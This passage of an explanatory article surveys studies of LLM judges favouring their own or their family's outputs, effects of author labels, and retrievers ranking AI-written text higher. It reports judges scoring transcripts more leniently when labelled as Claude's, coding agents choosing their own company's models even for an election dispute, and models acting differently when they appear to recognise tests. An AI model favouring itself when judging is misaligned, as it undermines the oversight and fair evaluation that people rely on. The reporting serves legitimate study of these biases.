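The control could also remove too much. If a judge favours any text that resembles its own, it will also favour a similar substitute, and the subtraction will cancel that preference. That makes sense when testing whether a judge favours itself in particular, but on a leaderboard a preference for similar models is also unfair. Awuni and colleagues report that Goel, Struber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that judges favour models that behave similarly to them.

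Awuni and colleagues measured this for model families. Four judges each compared all six pairings of the families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge rated its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference.

As the cases of Qwen and Yi showed, the obvious measure of that preference, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, mostly reflects which family writes better answers. The reason is easy to see if one writes the average support that a judge gives to a family as a sum:

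support = 0.5 + strength + match

Strength is how well the family does with all four judges, compared with the average family. Match is any extra support from this judge. Both are deviations from an average, so strength sums to zero across the four families, and match sums to zero across both the families and the judges. If a judge's match with its own family is 6 points, its matches with the other three must average −2, so the difference is 8 points, or 4/3 of the match. The same applies to strength, so the obvious measure equals 4/3 × (strength + match). Comparing different judges' scores for the same family cancels the strength and leaves 4/3 × match.

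For Qwen, the obvious measure is 16.0 points, of which 8.4 come from strength and 7.6 from match. For Yi, strength contributes −8.0 points and match 7.6, for a total of −0.4. The correction lowered the measure's correlation with the quality of the family's answers from 0.95 to −0.24. Every family then received more support from its own judge: 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama.

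Apart from predictability, differences between the answers don't seem to explain these lifts. Without any adjustment, the odds that a judge supported an answer were 1.31 times as high if the answer came from its own family. After adjustment for quality, length, similarity of style and several other factors, the figure was 1.35. Adjusting for predictability, however, cut the effect by 61% on the log-odds scale, which lowers the odds ratio from about 1.35 to 1.12.

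This reduction doesn't prove causation, because adding a variable to this type of statistical model can change the other coefficients even if the variable has no causal role. Something else, such as a way of organising explanations shared across the model family, could also make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. The researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer. They suggest an experiment that varies the answers' predictability while keeping their quality fixed.

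If swapping the two answers changes the judge's choice, the pair counts as a tie, so the true preference may be larger than these lifts. Swapping changed Gemma's choice in 79% of pairs. Random error alone would change at most 50%, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time makes different choices in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p). A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would reach 79%. In the pairs with consistent choices, the average lift was 21 points instead of 6.7. The 21-point figure is probably too high for judges in general, since the judges had clear preferences in these pairs and some judges contributed far more of them than others.

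The researchers repeated the analysis in 72 ways, varying the prompts, the size of the judges and the treatment of ties. The lift was always positive, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without Qwen as a judge, it was 3.7 points. The experiment covered four open model families from 2024 and open-ended prompts in English, with no maths or code.

*Play Favorites*, a paper by researchers at Amazon Web Services, uses human ratings to separate the quality of an answer from a judge's preference for its own model family. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and trained raters and the same nine models scored each answer on qualities such as correctness and completeness. The researchers then predicted each judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for answers from its family. In their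 illustration, a judge gives 0.8 points for every point from the human raters and adds 0.25 for its own answers. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

GPT and Claude judges both gave a bonus to models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not, which fits the small lift for Llama in the panel of Awuni and colleagues. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for length or replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other families. However, if a judge rates a certain style higher than people do, and its own family writes in that style, comparing it with human ratings counts this as favouritism. Whether the cause is style or favouritism may make little difference to a competitor.

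### Results for newer judges

In the checklist tests of Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 had the strongest self-preference on code. It was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. The ratio was 12 for code from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from the same developer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratios were 1.8 for its own code and 1.6 for code from its sister model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

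GPT-5's ratios can exaggerate the effect, because it reached the right verdict on 97% of all tests, and a ratio becomes very large when a judge almost never passes unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its faults may be harder to find. To check this, the researchers sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. In the three hardest of the four groups, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15, so difficulty explains some of the effect but not most of it. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6 overall to about 1 among the hardest programs.

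When Pombal and colleagues tested the open models on following instructions, self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than when the judges checked requirements or gave scores. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees its own answer next to another, which may make differences in style easier to notice.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that many models favour other models' answers over their own. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by two other models. For the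 baseline, the researchers picked one of the two answers in advance and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, at 31 points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in only 19% of pairs, 23 points below its baseline.

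A model can get a negative score without being biased against itself, because the baseline accounts for how consistently a judge chooses but not for whether its own answers have the qualities it favours. For instance, if Claude values detail more than GPT-5 and Gemini do but writes brief answers, it will often prefer another model's answer that those two rate as equal to Claude's. A score near zero can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B looked neutral, but it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped.

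The task may also explain part of the disagreement. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured its own code but showed no self-preference when judging medical advice or whether answers followed instructions. Llama models marked down their own and each other's medical advice but slightly favoured each other's code. A single bias score for each model would hide these differences.

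### Leaderboards and mixed panels

Results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations scored out of 100, show how self-preference can affect a leaderboard. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges from different families, after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many. It led by about 8 points in the majority vote, so the extra points wouldn't have changed its rank. But Qwen3 235B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B were within 3.4 points of each other, so an extra 4.6 points could have put any of them ahead of the other three.

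Weak judges can distort scores much more. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and GPT-5 12.5 too few. Together, these errors were enough to erase a gap of about 23 points between the worst Gemma model and the best model in the study. Gemma 3 4B also overrated the two larger models in its family, by 8.5 and 5.8 points.

Small biases matter when all the scores are high. In *Play Favorites*, most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the bias. If humans have rated some of the answers, evaluators can estimate the extra score each judge gives itself and its model family, then subtract it from later scores. The correction only works for answers similar to those used for the estimate, because self-preference varies by task and was higher, for example, for open-ended questions than for summaries.

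Where there are no human ratings, the usual advice is to use a panel of judges from different families, which dilutes each judge's bias. If one of four judges raises a candidate's score by 6.7 points, the average lift reported by Awuni and colleagues, the panel's mean rises by about 1.7. This would still exceed the median gap of 1.1 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, although the two scales aren't identical. If both candidates have a judge from their own family on the panel, the lifts partly cancel, but a candidate from a company with no judge on the panel gets no lift.

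The make-up of the panel can therefore change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between their balanced panel and panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. When Qwen was the only judge, 22% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's, and when Gemma was, 58% did. Most of Gemma's disagreement probably comes from its tendency to choose the first answer rather than from family preference.

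Mixed panels also leave some of the bias in place. When Pombal and colleagues replaced individual judges with a majority vote of five, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On instructions, where the bias was already smaller, the changes were too uncertain to interpret. A vote can't remove all the bias, partly because judges from different families make some of the same mistakes. On requirements that every model had failed, they agreed more often than chance would predict about which failures to pass. A candidate can also resemble a judge from another family if its developer trained it on text that the judge wrote.

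Asking judges to compare answers on separate criteria can also reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the models with the largest biases, without retraining.

Awuni and colleagues advise evaluators to judge every pair of answers in both orders and publish how often the verdict reverses, to record how predictable each answer is to each judge, and to keep any one candidate's model family from dominating the panel. They also recommend reporting how results change with the panel's make-up. Removing one family from their own balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of the outcomes, depending on the family. If a candidate's leaderboard rank depends on those outcomes, it reflects the choice of judges as much as the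 candidate.

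## Judges that are told who wrote the text

A judge doesn't have to recognise its own writing if the prompt names the author. Researchers measure the effect of a name by giving a judge the same text under different names, some of them false. Because the words stay the same, a consistent change in the score can't come from quality, style or predictability.

Such labels swayed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in some of the news-summary tests, but when a label names a real model, judges may also be responding to that model's reputation. Saraf and colleagues found that the label "Claude" raised the scores from three commercial judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, but the same pattern would appear if all the judges rated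 anything labelled "Claude" more highly.

### Labels that name no model

Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by describing a piece of work in the prompt either as the judge's own or as that of "another language model", without naming any model.

Ten models served as both authors and judges. They selected story elements instead of writing text, so that writing style wouldn't affect the results. Each model picked the 20 most useful elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated this 30 times. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time. The judges then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

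Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a judge that gives everyone nearly the same score can seem to favour itself if the other judges rate its work poorly. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them also found no significant average effect, though the judges differed a lot.

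For the labelled test, the researchers found 40 pairs for each judge, made up of one of its own selections and one by another model that it had scored almost equally. The judge scored both again under each label, so half of the labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Who had really made the selection shifted them by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The table shows how each judge's average score changed from the score it had given without a label:

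| Judge | "Own" label | "Other" label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
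| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Every judge gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for work by "another" model. Claude and DeepSeek only added points for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only took points off for work by "another" model. On average, the "other" label lowered scores by about 0.28 points and the "own" label raised them by about 0.15. These two figures are less certain than the gap between the labels, because the researchers chose the pairs using the same unlabelled scores that serve as the baseline, and chance errors in those scores could shift both figures.

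The effect was smaller for research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 of them, and another model rewrote them all in a common style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. A general bonus for the judge's own work wouldn't lower feasibility, so the label seems to change what the judge expects of a proposal, perhaps towards something bolder and less practical.

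Chae and colleagues suggest that a judge favours work it takes to be its own, whether it infers this from the text or reads it in the prompt. On this view, self-preference was absent without labels because a list of ready-made sentences offers too few clues to the author. They also argue that familiarity can't be the cause, which holds for the label effect, but their argument from the unlabelled test is weaker. They expected a judge's own selections to be the most familiar to it, but all selections came from the same 200 sentences, and they didn't measure perplexity. The experiment also can't show that judges infer authorship when nobody tells them.

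### Developers' tests of their own models

Anthropic has Claude models review transcripts from safety tests of other Claude models, so a lenient judge could hide misconduct. It describes a check for this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the document that reports the company's tests of the model. The judge reads a record of an AI agent at work and scores how safely the agent behaved. In some records, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The judge is told that the record came from either Claude or another leading model. All the records actually came from a weaker model that was not among the judges, so no judge could recognise its own work.

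Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude as the author, especially if its instructions also identified it as Claude. Scores from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. Scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview shifted by less than 0.1 points, which Anthropic could not distinguish from zero.

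The bias also appears in later models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of 0.1 points out of ten. The card calls this "self-recognition bias", but the judge does not need to recognise its own writing because the prompt names the author.

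These shifts are smaller than most of those in the story experiment. One likely reason is that it is easier to agree on whether an agent misled its user than on whether a set of story elements is original, so a label has less influence. A shift of 0.1 points would rarely change the verdict on a single transcript.

Anthropic has an interest in finding little bias, because its safety reports depend on Claude judges. It did publish unfavourable results for several models, and Chae and colleagues independently found that Opus 4.7 responds to a label saying that a text is its own. But their study used a different task, so the low bias figures for transcripts still come only from Anthropic's own tests.

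The transcript test also can't detect whether a judge favours models that reason in the same way as it does, because every transcript comes from one weaker model. This bias matters to Anthropic, which used Opus 4.6 to score how well Claude models follow the company's constitution. The Mythos Preview card includes these scores and warns that a model may score well because its reasoning is similar to the judge's.

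### What Bloom counts as bias

Anthropic researchers also built a benchmark that covers other developers' models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another for a given behaviour, runs them and scores the results. The paper defines "self-preferential bias" as a model knowingly choosing an option that favours itself when it is supposed to be a neutral judge. In a typical scenario, the model chooses the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of which the prompt attributes to it. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how strongly the response shows the bias from 1 to 10, and a rating of 7 or more counts as a case. The benchmark tests each of 16 models on three sets of 100 scenarios.

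Bloom doesn't compare the model's choice with the one it makes when no option carries its name, so this rate doesn't measure the label's effect. A model that picked at random among four equally good abstracts would choose its own a quarter of the time, and the scorer might count some of those choices as bias. An earlier test in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did measure the change the name caused. Both methods still ranked four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration of Bloom, but the order of the other three depended heavily on how much Opus 4.1 reasoned when running the test.

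Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer. It more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, rather than spreading its choices more evenly over the options. Some low bias rates may also reflect awareness of the test. Sonnet 4.5 showed less bias in scenarios that it seemed to recognise as tests, and its bias rate rose slightly when the researchers removed these and other flawed scenarios.

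Bloom is not ideal for comparing Anthropic with its competitors, because an Anthropic model writes, runs and scores every scenario. Chae and colleagues' experiment is better suited because it compares each judge only with itself and needs no separate evaluator. The labels shifted the scores given by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 by about 0.3 points each, and those given by Gemini 3.1 Pro by twice as much.

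### Coding agents that choose their own company's models

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model write and run code. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, describes a teacher who had the agent Claude Code build a "council" of models from five companies for a class. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman, the model that writes the final answer. This prompted experiments with two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex.

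Claude and Codex showed no meaningful bias towards their own company when they reviewed code. They graded 25 pieces of Python code that the researchers had attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude gave about the same grades to code labelled "Claude" and "Codex", while Codex graded code with its own label slightly higher than code with Claude's. Both gave somewhat higher grades to code with a human label.

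The results were very different when the agents had to choose a supplier. In 25 tasks, they added an AI feature to an existing program and had to pick a software kit, the ready-made code a company provides for calling its models. Claude picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex picked OpenAI's essentially every time. When the researchers described the competitor's kit as faster and better documented, with invented figures, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not.

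In a third experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for 30 situations, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute, and chose a model as the judge. When they could name any model, both agents nearly always named their own model. Codex generally followed a recommendation to use another model, but Claude still chose itself.

To find out why Claude was so persistent, the researchers ran Opus 4.6 again without Claude Code:

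| Choice by Opus 4.6 | In Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's kit, free choice | over 80% | 22% |
| Anthropic's kit, after praise for OpenAI's | 88% | 16% |
| Itself as judge, after a recommendation to use a competitor | 92% | 7% |

So most of the preference came from the software around the model. Claude Code gives the model standing instructions and a list of "skills", one of which covers Anthropic's tools. In one reasoning trace, Claude wrote that the benchmark figures seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI, then cited this skill and its own identity as reasons to use Anthropic's models. But the comparison removed all of Claude Code at once, so it can't show which part was responsible, and it didn't cover Codex.

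Choosing its developer's products may also be a sensible default for a coding agent, since someone who uses Claude Code probably already has an Anthropic account, but that is a poor reason to make Claude the judge of an election dispute. An agent that reviews code fairly can still introduce bias by choosing its own model as the judge, since that model may favour answers from models in its own family.

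### Labels for human authors

The higher grades for "human" code fit an earlier result from a test of retrieval-augmented generation in which models also had to cite the documents they used. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions whose answer appeared in only one of the retrieved documents. Some documents were human originals and others were rewrites by Llama 3. Each was labelled "Human" or "LLM", correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

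All three models cited the right document more reliably when it was labelled "Human" and the others were labelled "LLM". For example, when the right document was a human original, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations were correct with these labels, compared with 44.8% when the researchers swapped them. The difference was between 5 and 16 points across the models and two sets of questions. It was still 3 to 15 points when all the documents were human originals or all were rewrites, so it didn't depend on who had really written them. The answers themselves changed much less.

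This result doesn't necessarily contradict the fear that models favour AI-written text, because a model can prefer AI writing and still prefer a human label. It is also compatible with the findings of Chae and colleagues, whose judges mostly marked work down when it was labelled as coming from "another language model". An AI label seems to count against a text unless it names the judge itself. Llama 3 cited even its own documents less readily when they were labelled "LLM", though the label didn't name the model. All three models are now old, and the newer coding agents only slightly preferred human labels. If the preference persists in current search products, a website could gain citations just by claiming a human author, a risk that Abolghasemi and colleagues point out.

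### Whether hiding names is enough

Hiding the author's name removes the label effect and takes almost no effort, so evaluators should do it wherever the judge doesn't need the name. It doesn't remove any preference that comes from the text itself. Some judges in the earlier experiments favoured their own answers without being told who wrote them, and disguising the style only partly reduced that preference.

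Names are also hard to hide completely. An agent may call itself Claude in a transcript. When a model revises its own draft, the conversation shows whose draft it is, and Chae and colleagues warn that this could distort its assessment. Evaluators can present the draft in a new conversation without naming its author. They can also have the judge score a sample of texts with the author labels swapped, to measure how much it reacts to names. If swapping the labels doesn't change the scores but the judge still favours its own work, the cause is the text or the judge's own opinion of the answer.

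## Search models ranking human and AI-written documents

A retriever's input rarely includes the author's name, so a preference for AI-written documents must come from the text and from how the retriever learned to score it. Dai and colleagues measured this preference using pairs of documents with the same content, one written by a human and one by an AI. Later researchers reproduced the main result but disagree about its cause. If retrievers inherit the bias from language modelling, search systems may have to correct for it whenever they rank documents, but if it comes from the training examples, developers can change those instead.

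### Rewritten documents and their originals

Dai and colleagues started with two collections of human-written documents. SciFact contains 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test queries, which are claims to check against the abstracts. NQ320K contains 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 test questions. Llama 2 rewrote every document, given the instruction "Please rewrite the following text", and ChatGPT also rewrote the SciFact abstracts. The models weren't given the queries, so they couldn't tailor the rewrites to them.

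Giving each rewrite the relevance label of its original is fair only if the rewrite keeps the same content. An OpenAI embedding model gave most pairs a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Human annotators, who didn't know which version was which, also compared 50 pairs from each collection. They found the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of pairs and equally well written in 86% (SciFact) and 90% (NQ320K). This is the best evidence that the retrievers weren't simply ranking better writing higher. But the sample was small, and the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues.

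The retrievers also did about equally well whether they searched only the human versions or only the AI versions. Contriever, a neural retriever, put a relevant abstract first for 54.0% of SciFact queries in the human collection and 55.7% in the AI collection.

The researchers then mixed the two versions and scored each ranking twice, once counting only the relevant human documents as correct and once counting only the relevant AI documents. Their main score, NDCG, gives more credit to correct documents near the top. If it covers only the first result, it is simply the percentage of queries for which that result is correct. If it covers the top five, a correct document counts 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth, and the total is scaled so that a perfect ranking gets 100%. The researchers compared the two scores using a relative difference:

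relative difference = (human score − AI score) / (average of the two scores) × 100%

A negative value means that the retriever ranked AI text higher. ANCE, another neural retriever, put a relevant human abstract first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and a relevant AI version first for 24.7%. The average is 20.0%, so the relative difference is −9.4/20.0, or −47%. The measure runs from −200% to +200%, so this difference is smaller than it sounds. When ANCE's first result was relevant, it was the AI version 62% of the time.

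The table shows the relative differences for Llama 2's rewrites, in per cent:

| Method | SciFact, first result | SciFact, top five | NQ320K, first result | NQ320K, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | +25.6 | +6.5 | +70.5 | +26.7 |
| BM25 (word matching) | +23.9 | +6.8 | +16.5 | +8.1 |
| ANCE (neural) | −47.0 | −14.2 | −26.9 | −9.4 |
| BERM (neural) | −37.0 | −13.5 | −51.8 | −20.5 |
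| TAS-B (neural) | −45.3 | −9.7 | −7.1 | −2.4 |
| Contriever (neural) | −25.5 | −5.5 | −22.6 | −6.5 |

All four neural retrievers favoured AI text, and both word-matching methods favoured human text. The differences were much smaller over the top five results, probably because both versions of a relevant document often appear there. With ChatGPT's rewrites, the neural retrievers' preference for AI text in first place was between 22% and 33%, while BM25 had no preference.

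Dai and colleagues suggest that word matching favours human documents partly because people wrote both the documents and the queries, and use similar wording in each. But *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching methods tend to rank AI documents higher when a language model has rephrased the queries. If more people let chatbots write their searches, word matching may come to favour AI text too.

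Re-rankers preferred AI text even more strongly than most of the retrievers did. Dai and colleagues used two, MiniLM and monoT5, to reorder BM25's top 100 results. For Llama 2's rewrites, the relative differences in first place were −42% and −67% (negative values favour AI text), although BM25 had favoured human text by 24%. For ChatGPT's rewrites, they were −64% and −59%. A search system whose first stage favours human text can therefore still rank AI text at the top.

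One group has since reported that systems for finding images from a text description also favour AI-generated images. Dai and others also built Cocktail, a benchmark that adds AI rewrites to many standard search collections in fields such as finance, medicine and fact-checking.

### Text compression and a training penalty

Dai and colleagues proposed that language models compress what they rewrite, keeping the main points and dropping minor details, which makes the text easier to match with a query. To test this, they applied singular value decomposition to the embeddings of each SciFact collection. This method breaks a table of numbers into patterns and measures the strength of each. Strong patterns roughly correspond to main topics and weak ones to noise. In the AI collections, the strong patterns were stronger and the weak ones weaker than in the human-written collection. The AI text also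 had lower perplexity for BERT, an early language model that many retrievers build on, meaning its words were easier for BERT to predict.

These results show how the texts differ, but not whether a retriever uses the difference. The researchers' remedy doesn't depend on the explanation, however. They added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = ranking loss + α × sum of max(0, AI score − human score)

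The sum runs over pairs of relevant documents in the training data. If a retriever scores the AI version at 0.8 and the human version at 0.7, that pair adds 0.1. If the human version scores higher, the pair adds nothing. The factor α sets the weight of the penalty.

When the researchers raised α, the weight on the penalty, for ANCE and BERM, the preference gradually moved from AI text to human text. Both retrievers still did at least as well on the original human collection. But the penalty never applies when a human version outscores its AI rewrite, so a large α can create the opposite bias. Developers would have to tune α and would need AI rewrites of their training documents.

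### Perplexity as the cause

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, much as Wataoka and colleagues had argued about AI judges. If so, AI text would rank higher because it is more predictable.

In the first experiment, Llama 2 rewrote the same documents at several temperatures. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely words, and varying it changed the perplexity of the rewrites but hardly changed their content. At lower temperatures, the rewrites had lower perplexity and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in each of three collections. Averages for whole collections hide the variation between documents, so these correlations don't show how well perplexity predicts which of two documents will rank higher.

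To isolate the effect of perplexity, the researchers drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this graph, a retriever's score depends on perplexity and on true relevance, which depends on the meaning of the query and the document. Perplexity depends on who wrote the document but also on its meaning, since casual conversation is more predictable than a research paper. Comparing scores with perplexities directly would therefore mix the effects of style and meaning.

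The researchers dealt with this by using authorship as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the suspected cause and has no other influence on the outcome. They predicted each document's perplexity from its authorship alone, then estimated how the retriever's score changed with the predicted perplexity. Because there are only two kinds of author, the method comes down to a division:

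effect of perplexity = (mean AI score − mean human score) / (mean AI perplexity − mean human perplexity)

If AI versions score 2 points higher and have a perplexity 4 units lower, the estimated effect is −0.5 points per unit of perplexity. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, and 10 of those were significant.

This calculation attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, which is correct only if, as the researchers assumed, authorship affects the score in no other way. AI rewrites also tend to be shorter and to use slightly rarer words. If one of those features were the real cause, the calculation would give the same result.

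Wang and colleagues also offered a theory of why retrievers would respond to perplexity. BERT learns language by filling in hidden words, while training for search brings the embeddings of a query and a relevant document closer together. The researchers compared the gradients of the two losses, which describe how each loss changes when the document's embedding changes slightly. Under certain conditions, they proved that

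gradient of retrieval loss = K × gradient of word-prediction loss

Here K is a table of positive numbers, multiplied entry by entry. Because they are positive, a small change that makes a document's words easier to predict should also raise its relevance score.

The proof requires the average embeddings of a query and a relevant document to point in exactly the same direction, and it requires training for search to leave the link between embeddings and words unchanged. Real retrievers can meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also simplifies the step that turns the model's output into probabilities. But the theory predicts that retrievers that are better at filling in missing words rank documents better, and five of the six retrievers fitted this pattern. It also implies that the same ability makes them more sensitive to perplexity, so better retrievers would be more biased.

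The proposed repair works when the system ranks documents, without retraining:

corrected score = original score − effect of perplexity × perplexity

With an effect of −0.5, the correction adds 5 points to a document with a perplexity of 10 and 3 points to one with a perplexity of 6, which offsets the advantage of predictable text. The researchers estimated the effect on documents from the general web collection and needed only 128 training examples. A search system can compute each document's perplexity in advance and store it. The table shows the relative difference over the top three results, in per cent, before and after the correction.

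| Retriever | General web questions | Covid-19 research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −24 → +6 | −40 → −18 | −3 → +29 |
| RoBERTa | −36 → +4 | −48 → −11 | −31 → +32 |
| ANCE | −21 → +35 | −34 → −2 | −2 → +26 |
| TAS-B | −49 → −10 | −73 → −37 | −2 → +23 |
| Contriever | −22 → −5 | −62 → −31 | −7 → +2 |
| coCondenser | −19 → +10 | −68 → −45 | −6 → +1 |

The correction always moved the ranking towards human text and usually lowered search quality by less than 2 points. But it was too weak for the Covid-19 collection and often too strong for the scientific papers. In five of the 18 cases, it left a larger imbalance than before, now in favour of human text. So one fixed adjustment for perplexity doesn't match the size of the bias across collections.

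### Retrievers before and after relevance training

The neural retrievers in the original experiment also shared a training dataset, MS MARCO, which is a large public collection of search queries and passages with relevance labels. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) therefore tested retrievers at several stages of training.

They chose E5, Contriever and two versions of AugTriever, which are available in a form that has learned to match texts without human relevance labels. They tested these early versions, then trained them on MS MARCO, on the human-written version of the test collection, or on Llama 2's rewrite of it. For Contriever, they used an existing version trained on MS MARCO. The table shows the relative difference for the first result, in per cent:

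| Retriever and test collection | No relevance labels | MS MARCO | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
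| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before relevance training, the retrievers had no common preference between human and AI text. Contriever favoured human text in both collections, while E5 strongly favoured AI text in one and human text in the other. These results are hard to explain if the bias comes from language modelling, because the retrievers had already learned to predict words.

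After training on MS MARCO, the retrievers favoured AI text in seven of the eight cases. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards AI text. In three cases, though, the training reduced or reversed a stronger initial preference for AI text. The training also seems to have damaged some retrievers. AugTriever TQGen+ put a relevant document first for 46% of SciFact queries before training, but for less than 10% afterwards. Its relative difference of −75.9% comes from only 20 AI documents and 9 human ones. Contriever is a more convincing example because it switched from favouring human text to favouring AI text in both collections and still worked well.

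The last two columns give the cleanest comparison, because the training differed only in whether humans or AI wrote the passages. In all eight cases, training on AI-written passages shifted the preference towards AI text compared with training on human-written ones. For Contriever on NQ320K, the relative difference was +96.4% after training on human-written passages and −49.7% after training on AI-written ones. Developers who train retrievers on AI-written passages could therefore create or strengthen the bias without intending to.

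Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They reattached BERT's word-prediction component to each retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to that retriever, and counted how often the more predictable version of a passage also received the higher relevance score. Guessing would give 50%, and the results were close to that or lower. For Contriever on SciFact, the figure was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, even though the trained version favoured AI text.

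This is strong evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but the measured perplexities may be unreliable because training had changed the retrievers since the word-prediction component last worked with them. Random errors would push the agreement towards 50% and could hide a real effect, but they explain figures below 50% less well.

### Surface features of relevant documents

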